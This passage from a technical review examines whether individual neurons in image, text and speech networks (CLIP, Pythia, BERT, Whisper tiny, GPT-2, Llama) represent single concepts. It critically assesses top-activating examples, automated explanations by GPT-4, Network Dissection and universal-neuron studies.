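A context neuron for the programming language Go activates on the word "return" only in Go code, although many other languages also use the word. Such neurons may therefore help the model distinguish uses of the same word that call for different continuations.

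The researchers also set context neurons to zero. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the largest, which has about 524,000, zeroing one raised it by only 0.2%. The loss rose mainly on the kind of text each neuron was labeled for, which supports the labels. But the small effect in the large model suggests that the rest of the network can predict French text nearly as well without that neuron.

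Most of the neurons that seemed to respond to the names of particular kinds of athlete in fact respond to anything connected with the sport. The researchers found this by averaging the activation for each word in the vocabulary. The exception was the "hockey" neuron, which appeared to be a neuron for Canada.

### Neurons with unrelated meanings

One InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cats and cars, which have no common element, but some CLIP neurons are harder to classify. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The written words look alike, but the neuron also responds to other things associated with each meaning. Goh and colleagues call such concepts "conjoined" and suggest that the neuron may have formed early in training, before the network could tell the words apart. They acknowledge that the overlap may be a coincidence.

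The clearest failures in Pythia come from its early layers. For each of 21 two-word phrases, such as "prime factors", Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the phrase but not to either word in other combinations. They found many that passed this test almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The neuron whose top examples were mostly fragments of German words also responds to "prime factors", so a researcher could have given it a different convincing name depending on whether they used the narrow test or the top examples.

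Two-word phrases are well suited to sharing a neuron because only one can end at any given token, so no two phrases need to activate the neuron at the same position. A simple model of this kind of sharing predicts large incoming weights and large negative biases. The researchers found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of Pythia's layers, which is indirect evidence that sharing is common there.

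### Different datasets can suggest different concepts

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a problem that even careful study of a single dataset would not reveal. In their study of BERT, a Google language model, a "neuron" is one of the 768 coordinates of the model's final hidden state, not an MLP neuron. They took 624,712 sentences from questions on the website Quora, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels.

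On Quora, the top examples for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia collections, they were sentences that begin with a date, and in the novels, they were passages about people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Each set on its own would have suggested a clear name for the neuron.

To see how general this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether they shared a pattern. Each set contained either the top examples for a neuron, the top examples for a random direction (a random weighted combination of all 768 coordinates), or random sentences.

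| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The researchers' main explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so each dataset forms its own region with clusters of related sentences inside it. The sentences furthest along any direction are likely to come from the same cluster and therefore to resemble each other, even if the direction means nothing. Unusual sentences made the problem worse, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons.

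Pooling the datasets would not necessarily help. The ranges of a neuron's top ten activations on two datasets overlapped only 38% of the time. Otherwise, the top ten examples from the combined data would all come from one dataset, and researchers would miss the pattern in the other.

Some directions in BERT did keep a consistent meaning across datasets, but top-activating examples are a poor way to find them. Within a single dataset, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation in 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, and in 1.9% of pairs this happened in all four datasets.

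It is less clear how far the result applies to MLP neurons. The annotators found that coordinates were no easier to interpret than random directions, as expected without a privileged basis. Goh and colleagues say that, in their experience, CLIP neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, but *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an earlier report on image networks in which single neurons seemed no more interpretable than random combinations. Because the annotators had a high success rate with random directions, a convincing set of top examples is weak evidence unless random directions do worse on the same test.

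### Different concepts at different activation levels

A neuron can also appear to respond to one concept at its highest activations but to several at lower ones. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that each of these concepts tends to occupy its own range of activation. Their "neurons" are coordinates of a transformer layer's hidden state, mostly in the second-to-last layer. They used Llama-3.2-3B without further training, along with versions of BERT and GPT-2 that they had trained to classify text.

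For each category of text, they measured the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a coordinate's activation. The values roughly followed a bell curve, and in the coordinates most active for a category, the curves for different categories often had different centres. One coordinate in Llama had middling values for science and technology news. Stories with higher values included some that mixed technology with business, and stories with lower values included some with elements of sport or world news.

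The researchers then assigned each category the range from $\mu - 2.5\sigma$ to $\mu + 2.5\sigma$, which covers about 99% of a bell curve. To erase a category, they set a coordinate to zero only when its value fell within that range. For comparison, they set the same coordinates to zero on every input. On a set of news articles in four categories, the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

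| Model and method | Erased category | Other categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, whole coordinate | −87.1 | −15.5 |
| GPT-2, range only | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| Llama, whole coordinate | −93.4 | −66.0 |
| Llama, range only | −93.5 | −48.4 |

Restricting the change to a range erased the chosen category about as well and damaged the others less, which supports the idea that activation levels carry information about category. But if each category had a separate range, the others should have kept almost all of their accuracy, and in Llama they lost nearly half of it.

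The width of the ranges helps to explain this. Suppose two categories have bell curves of equal spread, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. The share of the second category's activations that falls within the first category's range is

$$\Phi(2.5 - d) - \Phi(-2.5 - d)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below $z$. This share is 93% when $d = 1$, 69% when $d = 2$, and 7% when $d = 4$. Two curves can thus have visibly different centres while most of one category's activations still lie within the other's range.

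The results also don't establish whether the ranges hold separate concepts. A curve detector responds less to a slightly rotated curve, so curves at the correct orientation and slightly rotated ones would fall in different activation ranges even though the neuron detects one thing. The Llama coordinate might likewise track a single property that business, technology and sports stories have to different degrees. Haider and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic if it ranks in the top 30% by activation for more than one category. A coordinate with large values on nearly all text would meet that condition without representing any of the categories.

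The claim is also hard to extend beyond a short list of labels. The Pythia neuron whose top examples are German responds to so many unrelated phrases that there is little room for each to have its own range. The ranges would also be hard for later layers to use. When one neuron is connected to another by a single weight, the signal it receives only rises or only falls as the other's activation grows, so responding to a middle range alone would require several neurons.

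### What a case study can establish

Case studies can support the claim that some neurons respond to one concept. The curve detectors are the strongest example because tests with synthetic drawings, blind labelling and a reconstruction by hand could each have shown that the name was wrong, and none did. The French neuron's activations on individual tokens and the damage from removing it are also consistent with its name.

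They give weaker support to the claim that a neuron responds only to its concept at every level of activation. Blind labelling across the whole range is the right kind of test, but random samples can miss rare concepts. Even if 800 randomly chosen activations all fitted the name, a second concept could still account for about 0.4% of activations at the usual 95% confidence level. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the examples with the highest activations in text where the concept is not expected, such as documents with little French.

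Neurons that researchers chose because they looked promising can't show how common single-concept neurons are. A concept also doesn't need its own neuron. OpenAI's researchers found that CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but they could not find a San Francisco neuron. A neuron that nobody can interpret may still have a clear role. Gorton (2024) found that some InceptionV1 neurons that had resisted interpretation help to represent interpretable features.

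Case studies give the least support to exclusive use, since a neuron's activations don't show what later layers do with them. In CLIP, the evidence points against it. The Trump neuron's weaker activations help to represent Mike Pence, and a neuron that responds mainly to question marks helps to represent "curious". Removing context neurons from Pythia did little harm to its performance on other kinds of text, which gives exclusive use some support, but only for the kinds of text that the researchers tested.

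## Close inspection of neurons in speech recognition models

Researchers find out what a neuron in a speech model responds to in much the same way as for images and text, except that they have to listen. Speech has the advantage that phoneticians worked out a detailed inventory of its sounds long before neural networks existed. They describe a consonant partly by its place of articulation, the point where the speaker narrows or closes the mouth. The lips block the air for "p" and "b", as *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* explains, and the tongue presses against the soft palate for "k" and "g". Manner of articulation is how the air gets through. A plosive such as "b" stops it completely, a fricative such as "s" lets it hiss through a gap, and a nasal such as "m" sends it through the nose. Voicing is whether the vocal cords vibrate, and it separates "b" from "p" and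 "g" from "k".

### Hidden units in early acoustic models

Older speech recognisers used a separate network, the acoustic model, to identify the phoneme in each short stretch of sound. Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2015), in *Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories*, trained such a network and examined each layer, first one hidden unit at a time and then as a whole. In every layer, they found single units that were strongly selective for particular phonetic features. Selectivity for certain manners and places of articulation appeared in the first hidden layer and became more explicit in deeper ones.

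Units that preferred the same feature responded to different examples of it. Two units that both prefer nasals might, for instance, respond to different pronunciations of "m" and "n". Such a unit covers several phonemes, but only some versions of each. Nagamine and colleagues argue that these units together give the network a good basis for recognising a phoneme however it is pronounced. *Understanding the Representation and Computation of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Nagamine and Mesgarani, 2017), a later study of networks that map sound to phoneme labels, likewise describes the network as forming prototypes that account for the variation within each class.

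These results measure selectivity, so a unit that prefers nasals may still respond to many other sounds. Phonetic selectivity also does not always appear in the first layer. *A hierarchical sparse coding model predicts acoustic feature encoding* describes a network that learned to represent sound with few active units. Its lower layers showed no distinctive preference for phonemes, while each of 173 active units in a higher layer strongly preferred certain phonemes.

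### Fifty neurons in Whisper tiny

The best-known study of single neurons in a modern speech recogniser is *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023) by Ellena Reid, posting as EllenaR. Whisper has an encoder, which turns sound into a list of vectors, and a decoder, which writes the transcript one token at a time. Reid used the smallest version, Whisper tiny, which has 39 million parameters and four encoder layers.

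For each neuron, she searched 10,000 two-second audio clips for the ones that activated it most. She then raised the volume around the moment of peak activation and named the sound she heard. Her table covers the first 50 neurons in the MLP block of encoder layer 2 (the third of four, because numbering starts at zero), with activations recorded just after the nonlinearity. Forty have a label and ten are marked N/A.

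| Kind of label | Neurons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One speech sound | 23 | "m", "r", "ch" |
| Several alternatives or a whole class | 9 | "j/ch/sh", "b/d", "vowels" |
| A short word or sequence of sounds | 5 | "the", "st", "air" |
| Noise | 3 | "white noise", "microphone" |
| None | 10 | N/A |

A neuron's number in a layer is arbitrary, so the first 50 are as good as a random sample, unlike hand-picked neurons. If 40 out of 50 get a label, the 95% confidence interval for the whole layer runs from about 67% to 89%. But this interval estimates the share of neurons Reid could have named, which is not the same as the share that are monosemantic. Only 23 of the 50 have a label for one speech sound.

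The method assumes that a neuron's activation at one position mostly reflects the sound at that moment. Two of her other experiments support this. When she replaced the encoder's first 50 vectors, which represent one second of audio, with vectors from silent padding, the transcript lost its first two words and kept the rest. She also found that in each layer, about four of the six attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) needed only nearby positions. The remaining heads use more distant positions, so a neuron's peak could partly depend on sounds outside the stretch she amplified.

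Three neurons are labelled "w", two are labelled "p" and two are labelled "th", so none of these is the network's only neuron for its sound. Each may respond to a different version of the sound, as the units in the 2015 acoustic model did, but the table can't show this because neurons for the same sound have the same label.

In encoder layers 0 and 1, Reid found no features that she could recognise by ear. She guessed that these layers respond to patterns of frequency. Her finding doesn't contradict the early selectivity in the acoustic model, because statistics can reveal a slight preference for nasals that a listener would miss. The version of *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* on her own site gives three examples of neurons in the last encoder layer, one for "said", one for "way" or "wait" and one for "f". These are too few to establish a progression from sounds to words.

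She also looked at neurons in the decoder's first layer. All ten top clips for neuron 10 are about food or meals, with transcripts such as "cheese" and "for lunch". The top ten for neuron 14 contain verbs such as "throw", "knock" and "swept". She labelled neuron 12 as numbers, particularly ordinals. Six of its top clips contain ordinals such as "20th", three contain other numbers, and one has the transcript "Amen Perth". "Perth" ends in "th", like "20th", so the neuron may respond partly to the ending. She chose these neurons as illustrations and showed only their top clips, so they are weaker evidence than the encoder table.

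### How finely to divide speech sounds

Reid reported that two encoder neurons each seemed to respond to one phoneme when she heard only the clips that activated it most. When she also listened to clips at other activation levels, neuron 1 responded to "sh", "ch" and "j", and neuron 3 to "c" and "g". She concluded that both are polysemantic.

The sounds in each group are similar. "Ch" and "j" differ only in voicing, and both end with the kind of friction heard in "sh". If "c" means the "k" sound, as the table's label "c/q" suggests, neuron 3's two sounds also differ only in voicing. Neither neuron is therefore a clear case of unrelated meanings, as an image neuron that responds to cats and cars would be. If each phoneme counts as a concept, both neurons are polysemantic, and Whisper must distinguish these phonemes to tell "sheep", "cheap" and "jeep" apart. If a concept is instead a way of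 producing sound, each neuron may represent only one.

The "b/d" neuron is harder to judge, because phoneticians can group consonants in more than one way. "B" and "d" are both voiced plosives, but speakers make "b" with the lips and "d" with the tongue behind the upper teeth. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (Ciferri, Boccato and colleagues, 2026), which uses Whisper to predict signals from electrodes on the human brain, groups most consonants by where in the mouth they are made. That puts "b" with "p" and "m", and "d" with "t", "n", "s" and "z", so the neuron responds to two categories. But slides by Mesgarani show sites in human auditory cortex that respond most strongly to groups such as plosives, fricatives or nasals, which would put "b" and "d" in the same category.

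Consonants have so many properties that a researcher can find something in common between almost any two. A name for a neuron is more convincing if it correctly predicts responses to sounds that weren't used to choose it. If neuron 24, labelled "b/d", detects voiced plosives, it should also respond to "g". If it doesn't, the researcher could call it a detector of voiced plosives made at the front of the mouth, but "b" and "d" are the only such sounds in English, so the new name would predict nothing more than the label does. Likewise, if neuron 1 detects the place where "sh", "ch" and "j" are made, it should also respond to the middle consonant of "measure".

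The network could still distinguish phonemes even if its neurons have coarse labels. Neuron 32 is labelled "d", so a later layer could in principle detect "b" when neuron 24 is active and neuron 32 is not. The network would then represent "b" by a combination of neurons, even though each has a sensible phonetic description.

A label can also be too coarse to reveal a mixture. Reid wrote her labels in ordinary spelling, and "th" spells two English phonemes, the ones in "thin" and "this", so the label "th" doesn't show whether a neuron responds to one or both. A smaller problem is that neuron 16 is labelled with a lower-case "l", a consonant, in one version of the table and a capital "I", a vowel, in the other. The two letters look almost identical.

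### A second listener and the negative activations

Konstantine Sadov later built FREUD, an open-source tool for examining Whisper, with support from the Mozilla Builders programme. It shows spectrograms of the recordings that most activate a chosen neuron and marks where the activation is strong. In *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, Sadov found that the strongest activations matched Reid's table. This shows that a second listener could hear the same sounds, although Sadov already knew which sounds to expect.

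Sadov's documentation for *FREUD* notes a possible exception. Reid had named neuron 38 after the sound of a microphone turning on, but to Sadov it seemed most active at the start of an exclamation. Sadov found another unusual neuron, number 1110, which activates before pauses where a transcript would have a comma.

He heard a wider mix of sounds from neuron 1 than Reid did, including "tr", "s" and "dr", but drew a different conclusion. These all sound somewhat like "j", so high activations might mean that "j" is almost certainly present and lower ones that it is less certain. Activation ranges in text models pose the same problem, because one graded concept and several separate ones can look alike. Altering a recording in small steps from "j" to "s" would help to distinguish the two cases, since a graded detector should respond less with each step.

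The negative activations worried Sadov more. He expected a strongly negative value to mean that a sound was definitely absent, but the "m" neuron's most negative activations also occurred on "m", and neuron 1's often came just before and after its strong positive ones. He took this "bookending" as evidence that the neurons don't encode phonemes in a simple linear way.

The nonlinearity offers a simpler explanation. Whisper uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that turns a sum $z$ into $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is again the bell-curve probability. Some values are:

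| Sum before GELU | −3 | −2 | −0.75 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | −0.004 | −0.05 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.95 |

GELU's minimum is about −0.17, which it reaches when the sum is slightly negative. A very negative sum, the strongest sign that a sound is absent, gives almost zero. Suppose a neuron's sum is −3 during other sounds and rises gradually to 2 during an "m". Its activation starts near zero, dips to −0.17, climbs to 1.95, and dips again as the "m" ends. These dips would explain the bookends Sadov saw between −0.17 and −0.15. They would appear even if the neuron responded only to "m".

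This explanation also fits his observation that isolated negative activations of neuron 1 tend to occur on "s". A sound that partly resembles "j" could raise the sum from very negative to slightly negative without pushing it above zero. The negative activations are therefore weak evidence against single-concept neurons, and anyone studying them should also look at the sum before GELU.

### How far to trust the labels

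The labels probably reflect real regularities. If "m" made up 3% of speech sounds, ten peaks at random moments would almost never all fall on it. It is harder to show that the neurons are special, because a random combination of the layer's neurons might also have top clips that share a sound. In BERT, random directions had top sentences with a shared pattern about as often as neurons did, so the Whisper study needed the same comparison.

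Two informal comparisons suggest that people don't hear phonemes in everything. Reid heard nothing recognisable in the first two layers, and Sadov's documentation for *FREUD* reports that single coordinates of the residual stream in the same block made no sense to a listener; one alternated between high and low about every 0.7 seconds. But neither researcher reported how many neurons or coordinates they tried, and both knew which part of the network each clip came from. A proper test would mix clips from neurons, random directions and an early layer, and ask several listeners to name the sounds without telling them the source.

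Reid acknowledged that relying on recordings from a dataset might bias the features she found towards that dataset. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, more than 100,000 times as much as she searched, so some of the ten unnamed neurons may respond to sounds that were rare in or missing from her clips. She published no account of what happens at lower activations for 38 of the 40 named neurons.

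It is also uncertain whether larger models have similar neurons. The biggest Whisper models have about 1.5 billion parameters, nearly 40 times as many as Whisper tiny. Sadov later studied these models, but he examined features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons.

### Research since 2025

More recent work on Whisper has mostly taken the same approach. Some studies use sparse autoencoders, including *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026), which applies them to every encoder layer. Others examine whole layers. *Under the Hood* (Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen) tested how each encoder layer of Whisper large-v3 represents articulatory features, which shows what information a layer contains but not whether any one neuron carries it.

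Some studies have examined single neurons in related models. *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech-Text Models* (2026) ranks neurons by how well their activations identify a language at the first, sixth and eleventh steps of generating the output. It distinguishes neurons that represent a language from those that control which language the model produces. The paper describes neuron-level studies of multilingual speech–text models as scarce.

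In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) call Reid's post the first large-scale interpretability analysis of Whisper. They studied layers and attention heads, but one of their results affects how to interpret phoneme neurons. They made 700 recordings in which an unexpected word sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". In 153 of them, Whisper large-v3 wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one. Glazer and colleagues traced part of this bias to the encoder, which many researchers had assumed deals mainly with sound.

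An encoder neuron labelled "r" might respond to an "r" that the network predicts from context but the speaker never said. Ordinary recordings can't reveal this, because the predicted sound and the spoken one are nearly always the same. Whisper tiny has neurons labelled "l" and "r", and recordings of phrases like "white lice", where the context suggests "rice", would show whether these neurons respond to the spoken sound or the predicted one.

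## Counts of interpretable neurons across whole image and text networks

Reid labelled the first 50 neurons of a Whisper layer in order, so her results give some evidence about the whole layer. Researchers have made much larger counts in image and text networks by scoring neurons automatically. Each count depends on how the researchers measured how well a neuron matched a concept and on the cut-off they chose, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing both.

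### Matching image units to labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored the units of image networks against pictures with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. A "unit" here is one channel of a convolution layer. The method has four steps:

1. Run every picture through the network and find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
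2. Enlarge the unit's grid of activations to the size of the picture and mark the region above that level.
3. Compare the marked region $M$ with the pixels $L$ that carry a concept's label. The score is their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area that at least one of them covers, with both areas summed over the pictures:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

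4. Label the unit with its highest-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

This cut-off is lenient. If a concept's pixels cover the same total area as the unit's active region, an IoU of 0.04 requires only 7.7% of the active region to fall on the concept. But the cut-off is impossible to meet for very large concepts. If sky covered more than 25 times the area of the active region, even a unit that fired only on sky would fail.

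When a unit matched several concepts, Bau and colleagues kept only the best match. A unit that responds to both cats and cars could therefore count as a cat detector, so the method measures selectivity rather than monosemanticity.

The researchers had human raters check the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. In the last convolution layer, they accepted human-written descriptions for 194 of the 256 units (76%). They accepted the automatic labels for 71% of those 194 units, or a little over half of the layer. In the first layer, they accepted human-written descriptions for 57 of 96 units, but automatic labels for only 37% of those 57, because the label set had too few names for simple colours and textures.

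In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied the method to VGG-16, a deeper network, again trained on places. They used the top 1% of activations and had another network label the pixels. The 512 units in the last convolution layer matched 93 concepts: 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. More than 93 units matched a concept, since several units can match the same one.

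One of these units matched airplanes, with an IoU of 9%, although the training labels named only places such as "runway". The researchers then tested it on ImageNet, a separate collection in which 2 of the 1,000 classes are airplanes. A simple threshold on the unit's activation separated airplanes from other images with 85.6% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups. If the classes were equally large and the unit was equally accurate on both groups, 10,000 images would include 20 airplanes. About 17 of them would pass the threshold, along with about 1,440 other images. Only about 1% of the images above the threshold would show an airplane, so the unit is useful evidence of an airplane but, at this threshold, is far from responding to airplanes alone. A higher threshold would remove many of the false alarms but miss more airplanes.

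### What happens when the axes are rotated

A large number of labelled units would mean little if random mixtures of units could be labelled just as easily, as an earlier report on image networks had suggested. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 by applying a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolution layer, so that each new axis was a weighted sum of all the units. The rotation loses no information, and reversing it before the next layer would leave the network's classifications unchanged. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops.

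This is good evidence that neurons form a special basis in this layer. If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction, the rotation would have changed which concepts matched but not how many. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the work, concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than an arbitrary set of axes.

The rotation test doesn't show that the neurons stand for single concepts. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is still much less mixed than a sum of 256 neurons, so it could have a label before the rotation and lose it afterwards. Some random mixtures can also get a label by this method, since 20% of the concepts remained after the rotation.

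The result differs from the one for BERT, where annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in single coordinates, but the two studies measured different things. The BERT coordinates came from a hidden state that in theory has no privileged basis. The annotators could also accept any pattern they noticed, whereas Network Dissection requires a match with a fixed list of labelled concepts.

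Training also affects how well concepts line up with units. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, considerably reduced the number of matches even though the network classified images slightly better. Bau and colleagues suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes. The training task mattered too, as AlexNets trained without human labels had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. One trained to predict the sound that accompanies a video frame did develop some detectors for people and cars.

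### Explanations written by a language model

Text has no ready-made equivalent of labelled pixels for most concepts. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, avoided a fixed list of concepts by having OpenAI's GPT-4 write the names. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the model under study on 50,000 pieces of text and show GPT-4 the 20 that activate a neuron most.
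2. Ask GPT-4 for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the explanation to a fresh copy of GPT-4, which uses it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that the explanation is no help.

OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each explanation's score is the correlation between the activations it predicts and the neuron's actual activations. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151. At that score, the predictions account for about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations (the square of the correlation). According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*,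 the explanations account for more than half of the variation in only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8.

A neuron may score low because it responds to many unrelated things, or because it responds to one thing that has no short name. GPT-4 may also have missed a good explanation, since OpenAI found that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote. The 98% of neurons without a good explanation are therefore not necessarily all polysemantic.

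The way the researchers chose texts for scoring also makes a high score weaker evidence than it seems. Most neurons are rarely active, so random text contains few of the activations that an explanation needs to predict. The published scores therefore use five of the neuron's top-activating texts and five random ones. An explanation can score well on these texts while missing much of what activates the neuron more weakly.

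### A stricter test of the best explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the explanation and on nothing else. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these passages fit the explanation.

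On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the inputs that fitted its explanation, and only 50% of the inputs that activated it fitted the explanation. Huang and colleagues call the 64% "precision" because they treat the explanation as a prediction of the neuron's activity. If the neuron is instead treated as a sign of the concept, as in the dog-bark example, the precision is 50%. A neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

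The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, however faint. This suits the claim that a neuron responds to one concept at every level of activation, but some of the failures may be weak responses with little effect on the model. The figures are for the best-explained 0.6% of neurons, so 0.6% is not the share of neurons that are monosemantic.

Huang and colleagues use a simple example to show how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring reveals the mistake only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance is

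$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

Texts that people or models write to fit the explanation would expose the mistake much more often. EleutherAI, an AI research group, uses another scoring method, in which a language model sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are correct. The texts come from each tenth of the neuron's activation range, so weaker activations count too.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. They replaced a neuron's activation with the value it had for "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron alone represented the year, the answer should change to 2001. They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, changing many neurons at a time and starting with those whose explanations scored highest.

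On most tasks, this worked no better than changing random neurons, though numbers were an exception. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the concept in the test sentences worked much better, but it still took hundreds of neurons. Changing a single neuron did not have the predicted effect on any task tested.

The failure with single neurons doesn't show that they are polysemantic, because many monosemantic neurons could all represent the year. But the explanations should have identified useful groups of neurons more reliably than chance, so the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the explanations to edit a model.

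### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons likely to be meaningful without choosing concepts in advance. They reasoned that if a neuron represents something important, other networks trained on the same data may develop a neuron for it too. They compared five GPT2-medium models that differed only in their random starting weights, and recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens.

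For each neuron $i$ in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. They then repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other models, much like the rotation in Network Dissection. The difference is the neuron's excess correlation:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

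Here $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation with one of the random mixtures. If a neuron's best matches average 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the mixtures, its excess correlation is 0.6.

Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, about 1.3%, exceeded 0.5, the researchers' threshold for calling a neuron universal. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT2-small.

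Most of the universal neurons the researchers examined have a clear role. The most common kind is active on one word or part of a word. Others respond to a letter of the alphabet, to the previous token, to a grammatical feature such as a plural, or to a topic. Some depend only on position in the text. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found at least one neuron that is most active on the letter itself and less active on tokens that begin with it.

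Universal neurons also tend to have large weights and large negative biases, and to be inactive most of the time. Gurnee and colleagues say one would expect this of monosemantic neurons. However, the earlier Pythia study also predicted large incoming weights and negative biases for neurons that many two-word phrases share. A neuron for one rare concept and a neuron for many rare phrases can both be inactive on most text, so these statistics cannot distinguish them.

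The share of universal neurons could be higher or lower than the share of monosemantic ones. A neuron could have one clear meaning in one model while the other four models spread the same concept over several neurons. Two neurons could also correlate strongly because they respond to the same common feature, even if each responds to different rare ones. The researchers suggest this as one explanation for the surprising number of near-duplicate neurons within a single model, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. Few of the near-duplicates had nearly identical weights, which fits this explanation but would also fit if several neurons computed the same feature with different errors, making them more accurate together.

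A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked these neurons during training. They appeared early, and more than 80% remained universal at later stages. Removing them significantly increased the model's loss. Universal neurons are therefore stable and useful to the model, but this doesn't show that each has only one meaning.

### More recent counts in larger language models

In 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model computes each neuron's activation by passing one weighted sum through a nonlinearity and multiplying the result by a second weighted sum, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

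The researchers therefore described each end of the range separately. One neuron activated most positively on text about eastern places, such as the eastern Sierra, and most negatively on text about the Pacific Northwest. These meanings are closely related, so it would be odd to call the neuron polysemantic. But a neuron of this type could represent unrelated concepts at its two ends, and a single description would hide that.

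For each end, a language model wrote 25 descriptions and the researchers kept the one with the best score. On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for those by a human expert on the research team. The automatic average is four times the GPT-2 XL figure, but much of that gap may come from the method. Choi and colleagues scored the descriptions with an activation-predicting model that they had trained on similar descriptions. With a larger model that lacked this training, the same automatic descriptions averaged only 0.38, and the human ones 0.34.

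The scoring texts also favoured strong activations even more than in the GPT-2 study, with 20 top-activating texts for every five random ones. The researchers say their descriptions don't represent a neuron's full behaviour, and give the example of "bible" neurons that are active on text unrelated to the Bible.

Other researchers have looked for several meanings in each neuron. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. That average is consistent with many neurons being polysemantic, but the count depends on how finely a method divides meanings, as it does for the groups of similar phonemes in Whisper. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that activate a polysemantic neuron as a mixture of groups, one for each concept, and looks for the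 best explanation of each group separately.

### Whether larger networks have clearer neurons

The theory of superposition suggests that if concepts share neurons because there are too few, adding neurons should reduce the sharing. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 by widening the last convolution layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 units to 768. Units in the wider layer matched more concepts, although the network classified images no better. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not significantly increase the number of distinct concepts.

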